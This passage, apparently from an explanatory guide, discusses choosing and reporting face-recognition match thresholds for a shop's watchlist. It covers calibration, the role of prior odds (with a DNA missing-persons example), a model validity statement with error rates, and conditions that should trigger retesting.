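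Score normalisation can have the same effect as raising T, including the rise in misses, even though the displayed threshold stays at 9. A shop that uses such an algorithm should regularly measure misses with volunteers and keep copies of the gallery for disputed alerts.

Formulas based on N don't account for poor photographs. An operator with many poor photographs may do better to require several matchers to agree, or to reject images below a minimum quality.

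The most flexible option is to report a probability and let the user apply the cost rule. The shop could then send staff to look when the probability reaches 20% and to intervene when it reaches 95%. But before any comparison, a visitor has only a 1 in 200 million chance of being any particular person on the list, so a match needs a likelihood ratio of 200 million to reach even odds. Few operators have the data to calibrate ratios that large.

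Calibration can also fail without warning. Brümmer and colleagues tested one speaker verifier on three sets of recordings. On very clean speech it separated speakers almost perfectly, with an equal error rate of about 0.1%, but its likelihood ratios were so badly calibrated that decisions based on them were worse than decisions made without the recordings. A second system, trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three sets. For the shop, it is safer to combine a fixed T that has a range of validity with a running count of how many recent alerts were correct.

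### Who supplies the prior

Anyone who reports a probability needs a prior. Brümmer and colleagues have the user supply it, because the software can't infer it from the recordings or from its training data. But users may have a stake in the answer.

*Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* (Budowle, Ge and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem in the identification of human remains. Laboratories may require a probability of 99.9% before naming someone, which by the cost rule treats a false identification as 999 times as bad as a missed one. If 5,000 people are missing and each is equally likely to be the person found, a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 gives a probability of only 95.2%. If a witness says that a particular person lies in a grave that holds 100 bodies, the prior becomes 1 in 100, and the same match gives just over 99.9%, which meets the threshold.

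This gives investigators an incentive to choose the smaller number, although using it means assuming that the witness is certainly right. Budowle and colleagues want scientists to set the prior before seeing the DNA result. They suggest giving both ends of the range to the deciding official, who can then judge how far to trust the witness.

The shop could also report a range. When T is 9, 44% of alerts are correct if one listed person visits each day, and 89% are correct if ten do. A supplier who advertises 80% has assumed five a day, and the buyer should ask what that assumption is based on.

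### A model statement

The National Physical Laboratory writes its results in a compact form, such as FPIR(180000, 3500) = 0.0%, which always gives N and T with the error rate. A deployer needs to add the conditions, the uncertainty and the prior. The shop's statement might read:

> The threshold is 9.8 on version 4.2 of the matching software. It is valid for up to 20,000 enrolled photographs, one per person, with the entrance cameras in their present positions. Staff compare the faces after every alert and do not approach anyone on the alert alone. We estimate 2 false alerts per 100,000 searches for the customer group with the highest rate (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6), and about 0.3 per 100,000 for all customers. To estimate the rate for that group, we searched for 150,000 different people from it, none of them enrolled, in a gallery of 200,000 photographs. There were 30 false alerts,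 and we divided the rate by ten because the gallery was ten times the maximum size allowed here. We did not exclude twins or other relatives. The system missed 49 of 150 enrolled volunteers, or 33% (90% confidence interval 26% to 39%). With 50,000 visitors a day, five of them listed, we expect about three correct alerts a day and one false alert every six days, so about 95% of alerts would be correct. If only one listed person visits each day, about 80% would be correct.

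The shop should test again when any of these happens:

- The gallery passes 20,000 photographs, or the shop starts to enrol several photographs of each person. In the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, going from one photograph per person to four moved the best T for clear images from 0.455 to 0.519. Enrolling five times as many people moved it only from 0.472 to 0.495.
- The supplier changes the model, the index or the way it adjusts scores.
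- The shop moves or replaces a camera, or changes the lighting.
- The mix of customers changes, or the shop adds entries from a new source.
- Staff record five false alerts in a week. At the stated rate, chance would produce that in fewer than one week in 100.
- The number of correct alerts falls. This could mean that fewer listed people are visiting or that the system is missing more of them, and only another test with volunteers can tell which.

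Records from live use can also show whether the original T was right. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), the FBI tracked its national fingerprint system for five years after deployment to find the threshold at which the system could declare a hit automatically.
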